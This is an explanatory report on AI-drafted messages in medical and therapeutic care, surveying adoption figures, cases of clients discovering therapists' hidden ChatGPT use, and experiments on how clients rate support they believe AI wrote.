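# Undisclosed AI in human care: does it matter ethically if clients believe their care is purely human?

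## What is AI-mediated care, and where is it already used?

AI-mediated care is care in which artificial intelligence (AI) produces, alters or guides part of what passes between a practitioner and a client. A practitioner here is any human who gives care, such as a doctor, nurse, therapist, counsellor or trained peer supporter on a helpline, and a client is anyone who receives it. Much of the recent growth has come from generative AI, software that composes new text on request, and especially from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

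The client often sees none of this. A message arrives signed with the nurse's name, with no sign that anyone or anything else helped write it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to clients. In many of them, raters judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies or better, and several studies reported empathy as a particular strength. A client can complain about poor wording whoever wrote it, but the drafts are mostly not poor, so any objection to not disclosing the AI has to rest on something besides the quality of the text.

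Part of the difficulty is that "care" has two senses. Care as a service is what a client could in principle get from any competent source, such as advice, a diagnosis or a course of treatment. Care as an attitude is concern for a particular person and attention to what she has said. The two usually occur together, but not always. A surgeon may operate skilfully on a man whose name he has forgotten, and a neighbour may sit up all night with the same man without giving him any treatment.

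*AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, relies on this difference when discussing sympathetic wording. According to the briefing, empathy takes real understanding and concern as well as the right language, so a message can feel empathetic to the client with no understanding or concern behind it. The briefing doesn't settle how much that matters to someone who feels cared for. AI-mediated care complicates the question because it also involves a practitioner, who may well feel the concern that the software lacks.

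Therapists tend to divide their tasks in a similar way. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* examined free-text comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries. The respondents accepted AI, with conditions, for documentation, educational material and reflection on cases, but they rejected it for direct therapeutic work and called the therapeutic relationship irreplaceable. They were volunteers with a professional stake in that answer, so their comments are better evidence of therapists' views than of how AI should be used.

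### Five levels of mediation

The five levels of AI mediation below range from AI that handles only the paperwork to AI that replaces the practitioner in the conversation.

1. Paperwork and session notes. Several companies sell therapists software that records a session, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the therapist then corrects or throws away. In Michigan Public's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, one therapist puts the job at two minutes per client, where it used to take her 15 to 20. (She also consults for the company that makes her software.)
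2. Support for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A doctor puts a question to an AI tool, reads the answer and then talks to the client in her own words. About 40% of US physicians use one such tool, OpenEvidence, for literature reviews and diagnostic support, according to The Hastings Center.
3. Drafts that a practitioner reviews and signs. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, has given its clinicians a tool that drafts plain-language notes to clients about their test results, for the clinician to check and edit.
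4. Live suggestions during a conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* describes a planned assistant from Epic, the leading American maker of electronic health records. During a visit it will bring up answers to questions that the clinician or client asks outright, and also to questions that it infers from the conversation. On a text helpline, the equivalent would be suggested sentences next to the box where the counsellor types.
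5. AI replying alone under a human name. A client texts her counsellor, and software answers as the counsellor, with no human reading either message. Health systems with drafting tools are at pains to rule this out. "There is no automation without clinician approval," says one of the managers whom WashU, the university in St. Louis, quotes in its account of the system that it shares with BJC HealthCare.

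The practitioner chooses her own words for the client at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 upwards the client may read or hear words that a model chose. Some uses don't fit clearly on either side of that boundary. Kuang, Pope and Zhang, in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 American therapists in 2025. One had asked ChatGPT for a worksheet with reflection questions for a client, and another had used it to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish. Both uses gave clients AI-written text, though few clients would take a worksheet for a personal message.

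The scale leaves out chatbots that are openly chatbots, because their users know that no human is replying. At all five levels of mediation, the client may not know that AI is involved. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* reports that Epic's assistant for clients, Emmie, helps them schedule appointments and explains their bills. Many people also choose to take their troubles to a chatbot. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes a survey in which as many as 77% of US psychologists reported that their patients were using AI. Open chatbots like these still raise many worries about safety and dependence.

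### How widespread it is

In 2024, Teddy Rosenbluth reported in The New York Times (quoted by Pinder on the website ClearHealthCosts) that about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 US health systems were using AI to draft replies in MyChart, Epic's portal for messages between clients and clinicians. Many of the clients did not know that AI was being used.

Use has grown a great deal since. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems in 2024. For 2025 the same three researchers put the comparable share at 61%, and at 77% once they included tools outside the record system. The later figures come from Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, who also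 broke them down by task. Several of the tasks line up with the levels:

| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Notes drafted from a recording of the visit | 73% | 1 |
| Clinical decision support (including older predictive models) | 54% | 2 |
| Portal messages to clients | 42% | 3 |
| Discharge summaries for clients | 34% | 3 |
| Chatbots that clients use directly | 32% | none, if openly a chatbot |

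The country has roughly 4,400 hospitals of the kind surveyed, so 42% means about 1,800 use AI for portal messages. That number can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure of 150 health systems, since one system may own dozens of hospitals, but use has clearly grown. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers AI of any kind, including billing software.

The hospital figures don't show how often clinicians use AI drafts. A hospital counts as a user whether its clinicians send ten AI drafts a week or ten thousand. At WashU and BJC, every outpatient clinician has the drafting tool. Clients there send more than five million messages a year, or over 400,000 a month, while the tool produces "thousands" of drafts a month. If "thousands" is roughly accurate, humans still write the first draft of most replies there.

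Psychotherapists who use AI often use general-purpose chatbots, with little encouragement from their employers. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 766 professionals in 30 countries, more than half of them in Germany, conducted between January and March 2026. It found that 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice at least once, and 84.7% of those users had used ChatGPT. Users most often turned to AI for treatment planning (41.9%), administration (41.4%) and educational materials for clients (39.7%). Only 18.1% of all respondents reported any institutional encouragement, and 81.1% had received no professional training in AI.

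Regular use is less common, at least in some places. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that 30.5% used generative AI for work every day or every week, mainly to look things up and check facts, while more than a third had never used it for work. Most psychiatrists who answered the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) did not use AI in practice; 26% used it for notes.

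Australian figures look much higher. Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, surveyed 278 clinicians, of whom 43.5% used AI daily for administration or to support their own work and 33.1% used it daily for "client-facing" tasks. The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because those tasks included transcribing sessions and translating as well as chatting directly with a client. Like Blease and colleagues, the researchers also used a convenience sample, and people who use AI are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

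It is hard to tell from this evidence how many therapists send their clients AI-written messages. The questionnaire in Blease et al. listed communication with colleagues among the possible uses of AI, but not communication with clients.

### How drafting tools work

Level 3 is easiest to study in the patient portal, the secure website or app through which clients write to a clinic. When a client sends a message, the software passes it to a language model along with relevant parts of her medical record. The model drafts a reply, and a clinician can edit and send it or write her own instead. The client receives a single message under the clinician's name. Some hospitals attach a notice that AI helped.

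Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Back*, interviewed 21 physicians at the University of California, Irvine, who had used Epic's version of this tool for at least three months. Most saw no ethical problem as long as they had the final say over what was sent. One compared it to signing off a reply that a nurse or junior doctor had prepared. Another said, "It's practically sent in my name, but it's not necessarily written by me." These physicians had joined a pilot and then volunteered to be interviewed, so they were probably well disposed toward the tool.

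Their confidence depended on somebody actually reading the drafts. One physician worried that overworked medical assistants might "just point and click". If that happens, a level 3 tool has in practice become a level 5 tool, without the client noticing or the hospital's policy document reflecting the change. The evidence from live pilots is fairly reassuring. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians used few of the drafts they were offered and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own messages and did not reliably save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. But the studies in that review date from 2023 to 2025, and as drafts improve, practitioners will have less reason to change them and may have less patience for reading them closely.

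In a larger 2026 study, Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 clients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system. They built a tool that compares AI drafts with clinicians' actual replies, and also tried it on six commercial models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the drafts often failed to match what a clinician would have written because they were too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, but the physician deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant.

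Much of this looks fixable, since adapting the AI to each physician's writing style raised accuracy by 33% and cut editing by 26%. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, guesses that drafts become really worthwhile once the physician has to edit less than 30% of the content. The researchers have not yet measured how long the editing takes in practice.

The drafts were, however, more likely than the doctors to express sympathy, for instance by telling a client with an upset stomach that the writer was sorry to hear about the nausea. The Dartmouth team sees this as a way to nudge hurried physicians into showing more understanding. A physician who checks a draft for medical errors has no particular reason to change the sympathetic sentence, so the words that express care as an attitude may be the most likely to reach the client exactly as the model wrote them.

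Epic built its AI reply tool for nurses as well as physicians, according to Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*. Suppose a client writes through the portal to say that her husband has died. Her nurse opens the message and finds that the tool has drafted a condolence reply. The draft is good, warm and not too long. The nurse reads it through, changes one line and sends it under her own name.

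Such a message provides almost no practical service. It contains no dose or advice that could be wrong, and its whole purpose is to let the client know that the nurse is sorry. She may well be sorry, since she read the news and chose to send the draft rather than discard it, and she might have written something similar on a quieter day. But she wrote only one line of the message herself, and the client has no way of knowing that.

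## What do clients assume, and how do they react when they find out?

A client who gets a kind message from her nurse rarely asks who wrote it. She assumes the nurse chose the words and gave her some attention. This assumption of human care is hard to study because clients seldom voice it, and asking a client whether a human wrote her message gives her a reason to doubt it. Much of the evidence comes from cases where something else had already disturbed the assumption, such as a therapist's blunder or a client's own suspicion.

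### Koko's two accounts

The best-known case, and one of the least clear, involves Koko, a non-profit whose users give each other emotional support on the chat platform Discord. For a few days in October 2022, Koko let these peer supporters ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject (level 3 on the scale of mediation). Supporters used the drafts in about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people.

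Early in 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, described the results in a Twitter thread, which Vice quotes in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling and Then Realizes* (2023). He wrote that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, and that supporters answered in half the usual time. But "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt "weird, empty". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived 4,000 people in distress, and that these people had recoiled when they found out.

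Morris then gave a different account. He told Gizmodo, for its article *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said Koko's users had known from the start, because Koko explained the feature when they signed up and marked each AI-assisted message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In a statement from Koko (2023), he repeated that recipients were told whenever the bot had helped.

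If the later account is right, Koko is not a case of undisclosed AI, and the only people known to have found the messages empty were those running the test. The case would then count slightly in favour of AI drafts, since recipients gave the messages higher ratings even though they could see that a bot had helped. Morris told Vice that Koko had no plan to publish the study, so outsiders can't check either version.

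Much depends on how recipients understood the label, which Morris said they "could decide to read or not". It showed that a bot had played some part in the message but not how large a part, since a draft the supporter had completely rewritten carried the same label as one she had sent unchanged. Users were also familiar with Koko Bot. When Vice's reporters tried the service, a chatbot guided the whole process. It asked what was wrong, passed the answer to another user, and offered that user stock openings to build on, such as "I've been there". Koko promised its users "real people who truly get you". Someone who had read both the promise and the label could easily have assumed that a person wrote the message and the bot delivered it.

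Morris's own reaction is still some evidence. He knew about the AI from the first day, but he came to like the messages less as he read more of them. He told Gizmodo that they were well written but "sort of formulaic", and that he could begin to tell which ones the supporter had barely changed. This was partly a complaint about GPT-3, which wrote far less well than the models of 2026, and readers may no longer be able to pick out the same signs. But he also said that the messages felt better when he could sense a person behind them, and better drafting might not give him that sense.

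No ethics board had reviewed the test. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the usual consent rules. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Gizmodo that anyone who goes outside the standard of care with new technology should "overly disclose what you're doing", especially with people seeking emergency or peer support.

### Clients who caught their therapists

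The cases that the journalist Laurie Clarke collected for MIT Technology Review in September 2025 leave no such doubt about disclosure. Al-Sibai retells them for the technology site Futurism in *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*.

Declan, a 31-year-old in Los Angeles, suggested during a video session that he and his therapist turn off their cameras because the connection was bad. The therapist then shared his screen by mistake, and Declan watched him type what Declan was saying into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. This is level 4, live suggestions during a conversation. Declan didn't mention it. He began to read the suggestions and offer them as his own insights before the therapist could voice them. He wondered aloud, for example, whether his thinking was too black and white, and the therapist agreed enthusiastically. "I'm sure it was his dream session," Declan told Clarke.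 When Declan raised it at their next session, which the therapist also charged for, the therapist wept and explained that he had run out of ideas for helping him.

Hope, who is 25, wrote to her therapist when her dog died. The therapist sent a tender reply about how hard it must be "not having him by your side right now", but she had left her instruction to the AI at the top. It asked for a "more human, heartfelt" version in a gentle, conversational tone. Hope, who had started therapy because she had trouble trusting people, felt "kind of betrayed". The therapist explained that she had never had a dog. That is an understandable reason to want help with the wording, but it also meant Hope now knew that the fellow feeling in the message had come from somewhere else. A clumsy note would at least have been the therapist's own attempt.

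Clarke herself sent her therapist a sensitive email and got a reply that was longer and more polished than usual. At first she was pleased, because the length made her feel that the therapist had taken time over each of her points. Then she noticed an unfamiliar font and some American-style dashes, which were odd from a therapist in Britain. The therapist said that she dictates her longer emails to an AI tool, but Clarke still had some suspicion that the therapist had pasted Clarke's whole email into ChatGPT.

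Clarke had taken length as a sign of attention. That is sensible between two people, since a long and careful reply normally takes the writer at least half an hour, if not an evening. With AI it takes almost no time, but a client who doesn't know about the AI will still make the same inference. So the assumption of human care includes beliefs about how much time someone spent and how closely she read, as well as about who typed the words.

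These stories can't show how common such reactions are. Clarke looked on Reddit for people who had caught their therapists using AI, and clients who had noticed but didn't mind would have had little reason to reply. The stories also mix several grievances. Clarke worried about where her private email had gone, and she would have had the same worry if the therapist had pasted it into ChatGPT for advice and then written the whole reply herself.

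### Suspicion on a helpline without AI

In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of volunteers by analysing 75,777 existing WhatsApp chats, with more than two million messages, from an emergency helpline that the Vandrevala Foundation runs in India. Trained human counsellors conducted all of the chats without AI assistance. They used a language model to identify 1,157 chats (1.5%) in which the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

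The low percentages fit a widespread assumption that care is human, but they are a minimum for the share of clients who wondered. They include only clients who said something, because transcripts don't show who wondered silently.

Of the 1,157 clients, 895 gave no clear opinion about AI, and many of these simply asked about it. Another 250 explicitly wanted a human ("Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai", one wrote), ten had mixed feelings, and two wanted an AI. The ratio of 250 to two is striking, but a helpline with human staff will mostly attract people who want a human, since anyone who prefers software can use it at any hour without contacting a helpline. When clients explained their doubts about AI, they most often said that it lacks empathy (226 cases), is untrustworthy (156) or is unhelpful (150). Only 32 raised privacy, which bothered Clarke so much.

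Clients didn't have very good ways of telling whether a counsellor was using AI. They tended to become suspicious when the counsellor didn't answer questions directly, sent repetitive or impersonal replies, or took a long time to respond. Slowness is an odd reason to suspect AI, since Koko's supporters responded faster when they used it. Shah and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes for these signs, such as heavy traffic, counsellors handling several chats at once and standard safety scripts. Some clients seem to have suspected AI because they felt that nobody was paying attention. A counsellor who sent quick, specific, warm AI drafts would therefore arouse less suspicion than an exhausted one who typed everything herself, so clients can't rely on their suspicions to tell them when their care isn't purely human.

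Clients' reactions depended partly on how the counsellor answered. In 975 of the chats the counsellor reassured the client, with replies such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" Of these clients, 534 (54.8%) then seemed less suspicious and 269 (27.6%) moved on to other things. In the remaining 182 chats the counsellor returned to the client's problem without addressing the doubt. Of these clients, 87 (47.8%) moved on, while 95 (52.2%) persisted, showed frustration or ended the conversation.

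When counsellors acknowledged the doubt, 82% of clients let the matter drop, compared with 48% when counsellors avoided it. Shah and colleagues conclude that acknowledging the doubt works markedly better. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody assigned counsellors to reassure or evade, so the ones who dodged the question may have been busy or curt ones who had already annoyed the client. Shah and colleagues also used a language model to classify the clients' reactions, including whether they had become less suspicious. And the helpline opens many chats with messages marked as automated, so some clients who asked early on may have been asking about a message that was in fact automated.

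The counsellors' best answer was "this is not AI", which they could give because it was true. The foundation forbids them to use AI on their own initiative during live chats, though Shah and colleagues can't rule out that a few did. In AI-mediated care, a counsellor with AI-suggested sentences next to her text box can't honestly give that answer. She can give a longer, more complicated one to somebody in crisis, or change the subject, which went badly about half the time on this helpline.

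### Reactions to imagined therapy

Surveys about invented cases can separate factors that occur together in real cases, such as using AI and hiding it. Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell did this in a study published in August 2026, which Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* summarises. They asked 201 adults (average age 43) how acceptable they would find therapy in five scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 7. One scenario had no AI. In the other four, the therapist used AI, either openly or covertly, to help with what they said to the client in either live video sessions or text chat. The scores for these four are calculated by subtracting the reported drops.

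| Scenario | Acceptability (1 to 7) | Drop compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.57 | |
| Text chat, open AI use | 3.68 | 2.89 |
| Live video, open AI use | 3.48 | 3.09 |
| Live video, covert AI use | 1.92 | 4.65 |
| Text chat, covert AI use | 1.77 | 4.80 |

Open use of AI lowered ratings by about three points, and concealing it lowered them by a further 1.6 points in video sessions and 1.9 in text chat. Respondents therefore objected more to AI in the conversation than to its concealment. However, the ratings for covert use were close to the bottom of the scale, and people who already give a practice a 2 have little room to rate it lower, so concealment may have mattered more than the ratings show. Willingness to continue with the therapy followed a similar pattern. Respondents who knew therapeutic chatbots were slightly more favorable to open use, but otherwise the results held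 across demographic groups and levels of experience with therapy.

Shaw and Bell infer that transparency "may be necessary but insufficient" to preserve clients' sense that their therapy has integrity. A practitioner could draw the less welcome conclusion from the same table that she seems to lose a lot of clients' goodwill by telling them about the AI, but none by staying silent unless they find out.

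The respondents were members of the general public, and it is easy to say you would leave an imaginary therapist. Someone who has got better over a year with a real therapist might forgive a good deal. The respondents also knew about the AI, but the client in the story doesn't, and until she finds out, she will presumably keep finding her therapy as acceptable as ever. The low scores therefore measure what people think of covert AI use, or how they expect to feel on discovering it, rather than what it is like to be in covertly assisted therapy.

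A direct test would follow real clients whose care involved undisclosed AI and record how they reacted when they found out. Researchers would have to conceal the AI themselves or find a clinic that had already done so and would admit it. Experiments that show readers the same text under different author labels are much easier to run, and they have isolated one part of the reaction, the effect of the label itself.

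### Do clients want to be told?

Most US adults surveyed say it is important to them to be told about AI in their health care. For *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 US adults in the summer of 2023, using a panel designed to represent the whole population. Asked how true it was that hearing about "the use of AI in my health care" was important to them, 62.7% answered "very true" and only 4.8% said it was not true at all. The average was 3.39 out of 4. Americans apparently care more about being told of AI than about being told when others use their health records or biological samples, which averaged 3.15 and 3.13 in an earlier survey with the same scale.

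The wish was stronger among older people, averaging 3.57 for those aged 60 and over and 3.14 for those under 30. On the Indian helpline, young clients were more likely to suspect AI. People aged 18 to 24 made up 61.3% of the suspicious clients whose age was known, compared with 53.0% of clients overall. The two populations are very different, but young people could both expect AI everywhere and mind it less.

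Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed 313 clients of a public health system in San Francisco that serves many poorer people. Of these, 92% wanted to be told when AI tools play a part in their care. Only 5% of those invited responded, though, and people with strong views are more likely to respond. The survey also came close to measuring directly whether clients assume their care is human. Clients are unlikely to suspect or ask about uses of AI they have never heard of, and while 84% of respondents knew about commercial uses, only 47% had heard that AI summarises medical records and 43% that it helps with diagnosis.

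Clients who want to know about AI don't necessarily want to refuse it. About 64% of these respondents said they would trust AI recommendations given to their doctors, which is level 2. But Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since "relying on" suggests that the doctor no longer uses their own judgment. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a small study of heart patients, two-thirds of the participants thought it important to be involved in deciding whether AI is used in their care. Others were happy to leave that decision to their clinicians, who they thought would know better, but still wanted to be told about it.

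Survey respondents give up nothing by asking for more information, and hardly any say they would prefer to know less. "AI in my health care" also covers everything from a transcribed note to a letter of condolence, so a person who says that notice is very important may be thinking of a computer reading her scans and have no view about who drafts her nurse's messages. Even a precise figure for how many people want to be told would leave open whether their wish gives practitioners a duty to tell them, which is a question about consent.

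Interviews and written answers show more clearly which uses of AI clients accept. *I Don't Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026) reports paragraph-length replies from 14 American students who had recently had counselling. One was "completely in favor of" AI for scheduling and invoices but cautious about note-taking. Another would accept any use that reduced the counsellor's workload without giving client information to an AI. As a group, they wanted AI kept out of the therapeutic conversation, and they expected counsellors to tell them about any use of AI and ask their permission. Their views on where AI belongs were much the same as those of the therapists from 25 countries. The sample is tiny and comes from a single university, but the students, unlike the therapists, have no jobs to protect.

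Yi, Wedgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, interviewed ten people aged 13 to 28 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour about messages very like the nurse's condolence. In Caring Contacts, a suicide prevention method, a care team sends a series of short supportive messages and asks for nothing in return. Most participants were wary of using AI for these messages because they thought it could make them impersonal when the subject was suicide, and they wanted clinics that used it anyway to be open about it. Their answers were about an imagined service rather than one they had received.

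The interviews also suggest that the assumption varies with the channel. Eight of the ten preferred to get such messages by text. One said of the patient portal, where she reported medical emergencies and paid her bills, "I wouldn't go looking there for a nice message." A client who sees the portal as a place for practical matters may expect less personal attention from messages sent through it, and so may be less disappointed to learn that AI wrote some of them. By the same reasoning, clients would be most likely to be disappointed by AI drafts in texts and private emails, where they expect a person.

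Clients may still welcome AI support. It's Complicated, a therapy platform based in Berlin, surveys clients and therapists each year. In its *AI Report 2025* (2025), which covered 225 clients and 80 therapists, 52.4% of the clients had used AI for their mental health or wellbeing, and 45.1% would welcome AI support between sessions. Among the therapists, 51.2% had experimented with AI, mainly for research, notes and educational material, and 64.6% feared a loss of human connection.

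The next survey, published in November 2026, had 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists. Balick (2026), in *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI, but 6 in 10 haven't told*, reports that 47% of the clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and only 13% found it harder. Respondents to It's Complicated's *AI in therapy 2026* (2026) answered an open invitation to fill in an anonymous online form, and people interested in AI were more likely to do so. The figures also mostly concern clients' own use of AI, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would react if their therapists used it.

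Still, they are hard to reconcile with the 250 helpline clients who insisted on a human, unless people care most about getting the kind of listener they sought. Someone who opens a chatbot late at night, perhaps because no person will see what she types, gets the software she chose, whereas the helpline client who begged the counsellor not to lie had chosen a person. If so, AI support that clients welcome when they choose it could still upset them when it is sent under a therapist's name.

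Clients keep quiet about AI as well. According to Balick's headline, six in ten clients who use AI for their mental health haven't told their therapist, but according to his text, six in ten have. Either way, at least a large minority bring a chatbot's ideas into therapy without mentioning it. That may well slow their treatment, but it differs from a therapist's silence about AI because only the therapist offered a human listener.

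## Does support feel different when people believe AI wrote it?

Hope felt betrayed when she found out that AI had written her therapist's condolences. The wording, the use of AI or the concealment could each have upset her, and she couldn't easily have said which did. An experimenter can separate the wording from the use of AI by giving two groups the same message and telling one group that a person wrote it and the other that AI did. Any difference in how the groups rate it, called the label effect, must come from what they believe about its author.

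A fuller design also varies who wrote the message, so that some people read AI text labeled as human and others read human text labeled as AI. Comparing all four combinations of author and label shows how much the ratings depend on the text and how much on who readers believe wrote it.

### The text and the label

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used this design with 1,454 US adults. Each participant read one question from a medical forum on Reddit, imagined having asked it, and rated one reply. The replies came either from physicians on the forum or from ChatGPT, and the researchers told participants, truthfully or not, which of the two had written theirs. These were the average ratings for empathy, from 1 to 5:

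| True author | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text scored about a point higher than the physicians' under either label. The chatbot label lowered the rating by about a third of a point for ChatGPT's text and a quarter of a point for the physicians'. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the label mattered relatively more, making a difference of 0.36 points, compared with 0.82 for whether ChatGPT or a physician had actually written the text.

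An undisclosed AI draft corresponds to the top left cell of the table, which has the highest rating. If a clinic starts disclosing its drafts, the top right cell applies. The rating there is a third of a point lower, but still much higher than for replies the physicians wrote themselves. The comparison favors ChatGPT, because these physicians were answering strangers for free. Research assistants who didn't know who had written the replies rated the physicians' replies as far more hurried (2.42 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.11 for ChatGPT's).

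Ruben and colleagues' sample was also oddly uneven. They kept only people who passed several checks, including remembering who the supposed author was, which left 978 people who had seen the physician label and only 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If many people in the chatbot groups had overlooked or disbelieved the label, those who remained may be unusually sensitive to it.

The lead for AI text appears in many other studies. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, raters found AI replies significantly more empathetic than those of health professionals. The two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling 13 of the studies gave AI a lead of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Results varied enormously between studies, and six of the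 15 had a serious risk of bias. The raters were also onlookers rather than the people who had asked for help, and in all but one study they definitely didn't know which replies came from AI. The review is therefore good evidence about the text, but not about the effect of believing that AI wrote it.

Results are more mixed when people know who wrote the reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Onlookers rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew which ones were AI. The same researchers describe an earlier experiment in which people who received correctly labelled replies to their own troubles felt equally heard by humans and AI. In an experiment with therapy transcripts, described in PsyPost's *AI therapy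 is rated higher for empathy*, readers rated the human text well above the AI text once they knew who had written each. Labelling therefore sometimes only reduces AI's lead and sometimes reverses it, and the one reversal here involved therapy.

### Messages with no label

Most clients who receive an AI-drafted message see no label. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) included unlabeled messages in an experiment at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. In late 2023 they sent made-up portal exchanges to members of a volunteer advisory panel, nearly all of them current or former clients, and 1,455 responded. The exchanges concerned a medication refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, and each reply named a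 human author, named AI as the author or named no author.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with AI replies 0.30 points higher than with human replies on a five-point scale. The difference was largest, at 0.43 points, for how cared for people felt. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with labeling it as human-written and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the human label and no label. When told that a human had written the reply, 82% were satisfied, compared with 81% when told nothing and 78% when told that AI had written it.

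The middle figure, for people who saw no label, is the most useful one for undisclosed AI. These people reacted almost exactly like those who were told that a human wrote the message. If they had seriously doubted who wrote it, their ratings should have fallen between the other two groups'. The simplest explanation is that they assumed a human had written it, as Cavalier and colleagues tentatively suggest. But the researchers never asked respondents who they thought the author was. Some may not have thought about it at all, and they would probably have given the same ratings.

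Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a similar pattern in an experiment on relationship advice. Readers rated the quality of AI-written advice 4.13 out of 5 on average when it had a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. These differences were too small to be significant by the researchers' strict standard, so they only weakly support the Duke result.

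The label lowered ratings only slightly at Duke, especially compared with the drop that Shaw and Bell found for open AI use in therapy, but the Duke respondents were rating a single practical message rather than a whole way of doing therapy. The label lowered ratings about as much for the refill as for the possible cancer, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected people to mind AI less in routine matters. They suggest that clients had not yet formed such specific preferences in 2023, or that the sample was too small to detect them. Respondents may also have felt little about the possible cancer because the scan was hypothetical and not their own.

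### Understanding, sharing and caring

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received replies. In the first study, some participants believed they had been paired with an AI and others with another participant. They wrote about a recent experience, waited 60 seconds and read the reply. AI wrote all the replies, so the two groups differed only in what they believed.

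People found a reply more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human, rather than AI, had written it. They also reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. In the first study, the gap in empathy was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. The gap recurred with shorter and longer replies, different delays and different language models.

The gap also depended on the kind of empathy in the reply. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes AI replies that emphasised either understanding what the person felt, sharing the feeling or caring about the person's welfare. The label made almost no difference to ratings of replies that focused on understanding, but people rated sharing and caring replies higher if they thought a human wrote them. This is reasonable, since software can show that it has understood a problem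 by describing it accurately, but an accurate description doesn't prove that anyone shares the feeling or cares. The finding also means that the sympathetic sentences in a draft, which a busy practitioner is least likely to change, lose the most value if the client learns that AI wrote them.

Festor and colleagues dispute how strong this effect is. Their first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, found no significant label effect on any measure. But 288 of the original 931 participants couldn't correctly recall what the researchers had told them, and a label is unlikely to affect people who don't notice it. In a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and of shared feeling from 3.41 to 3.08. The drops for understanding and caring were not significant.

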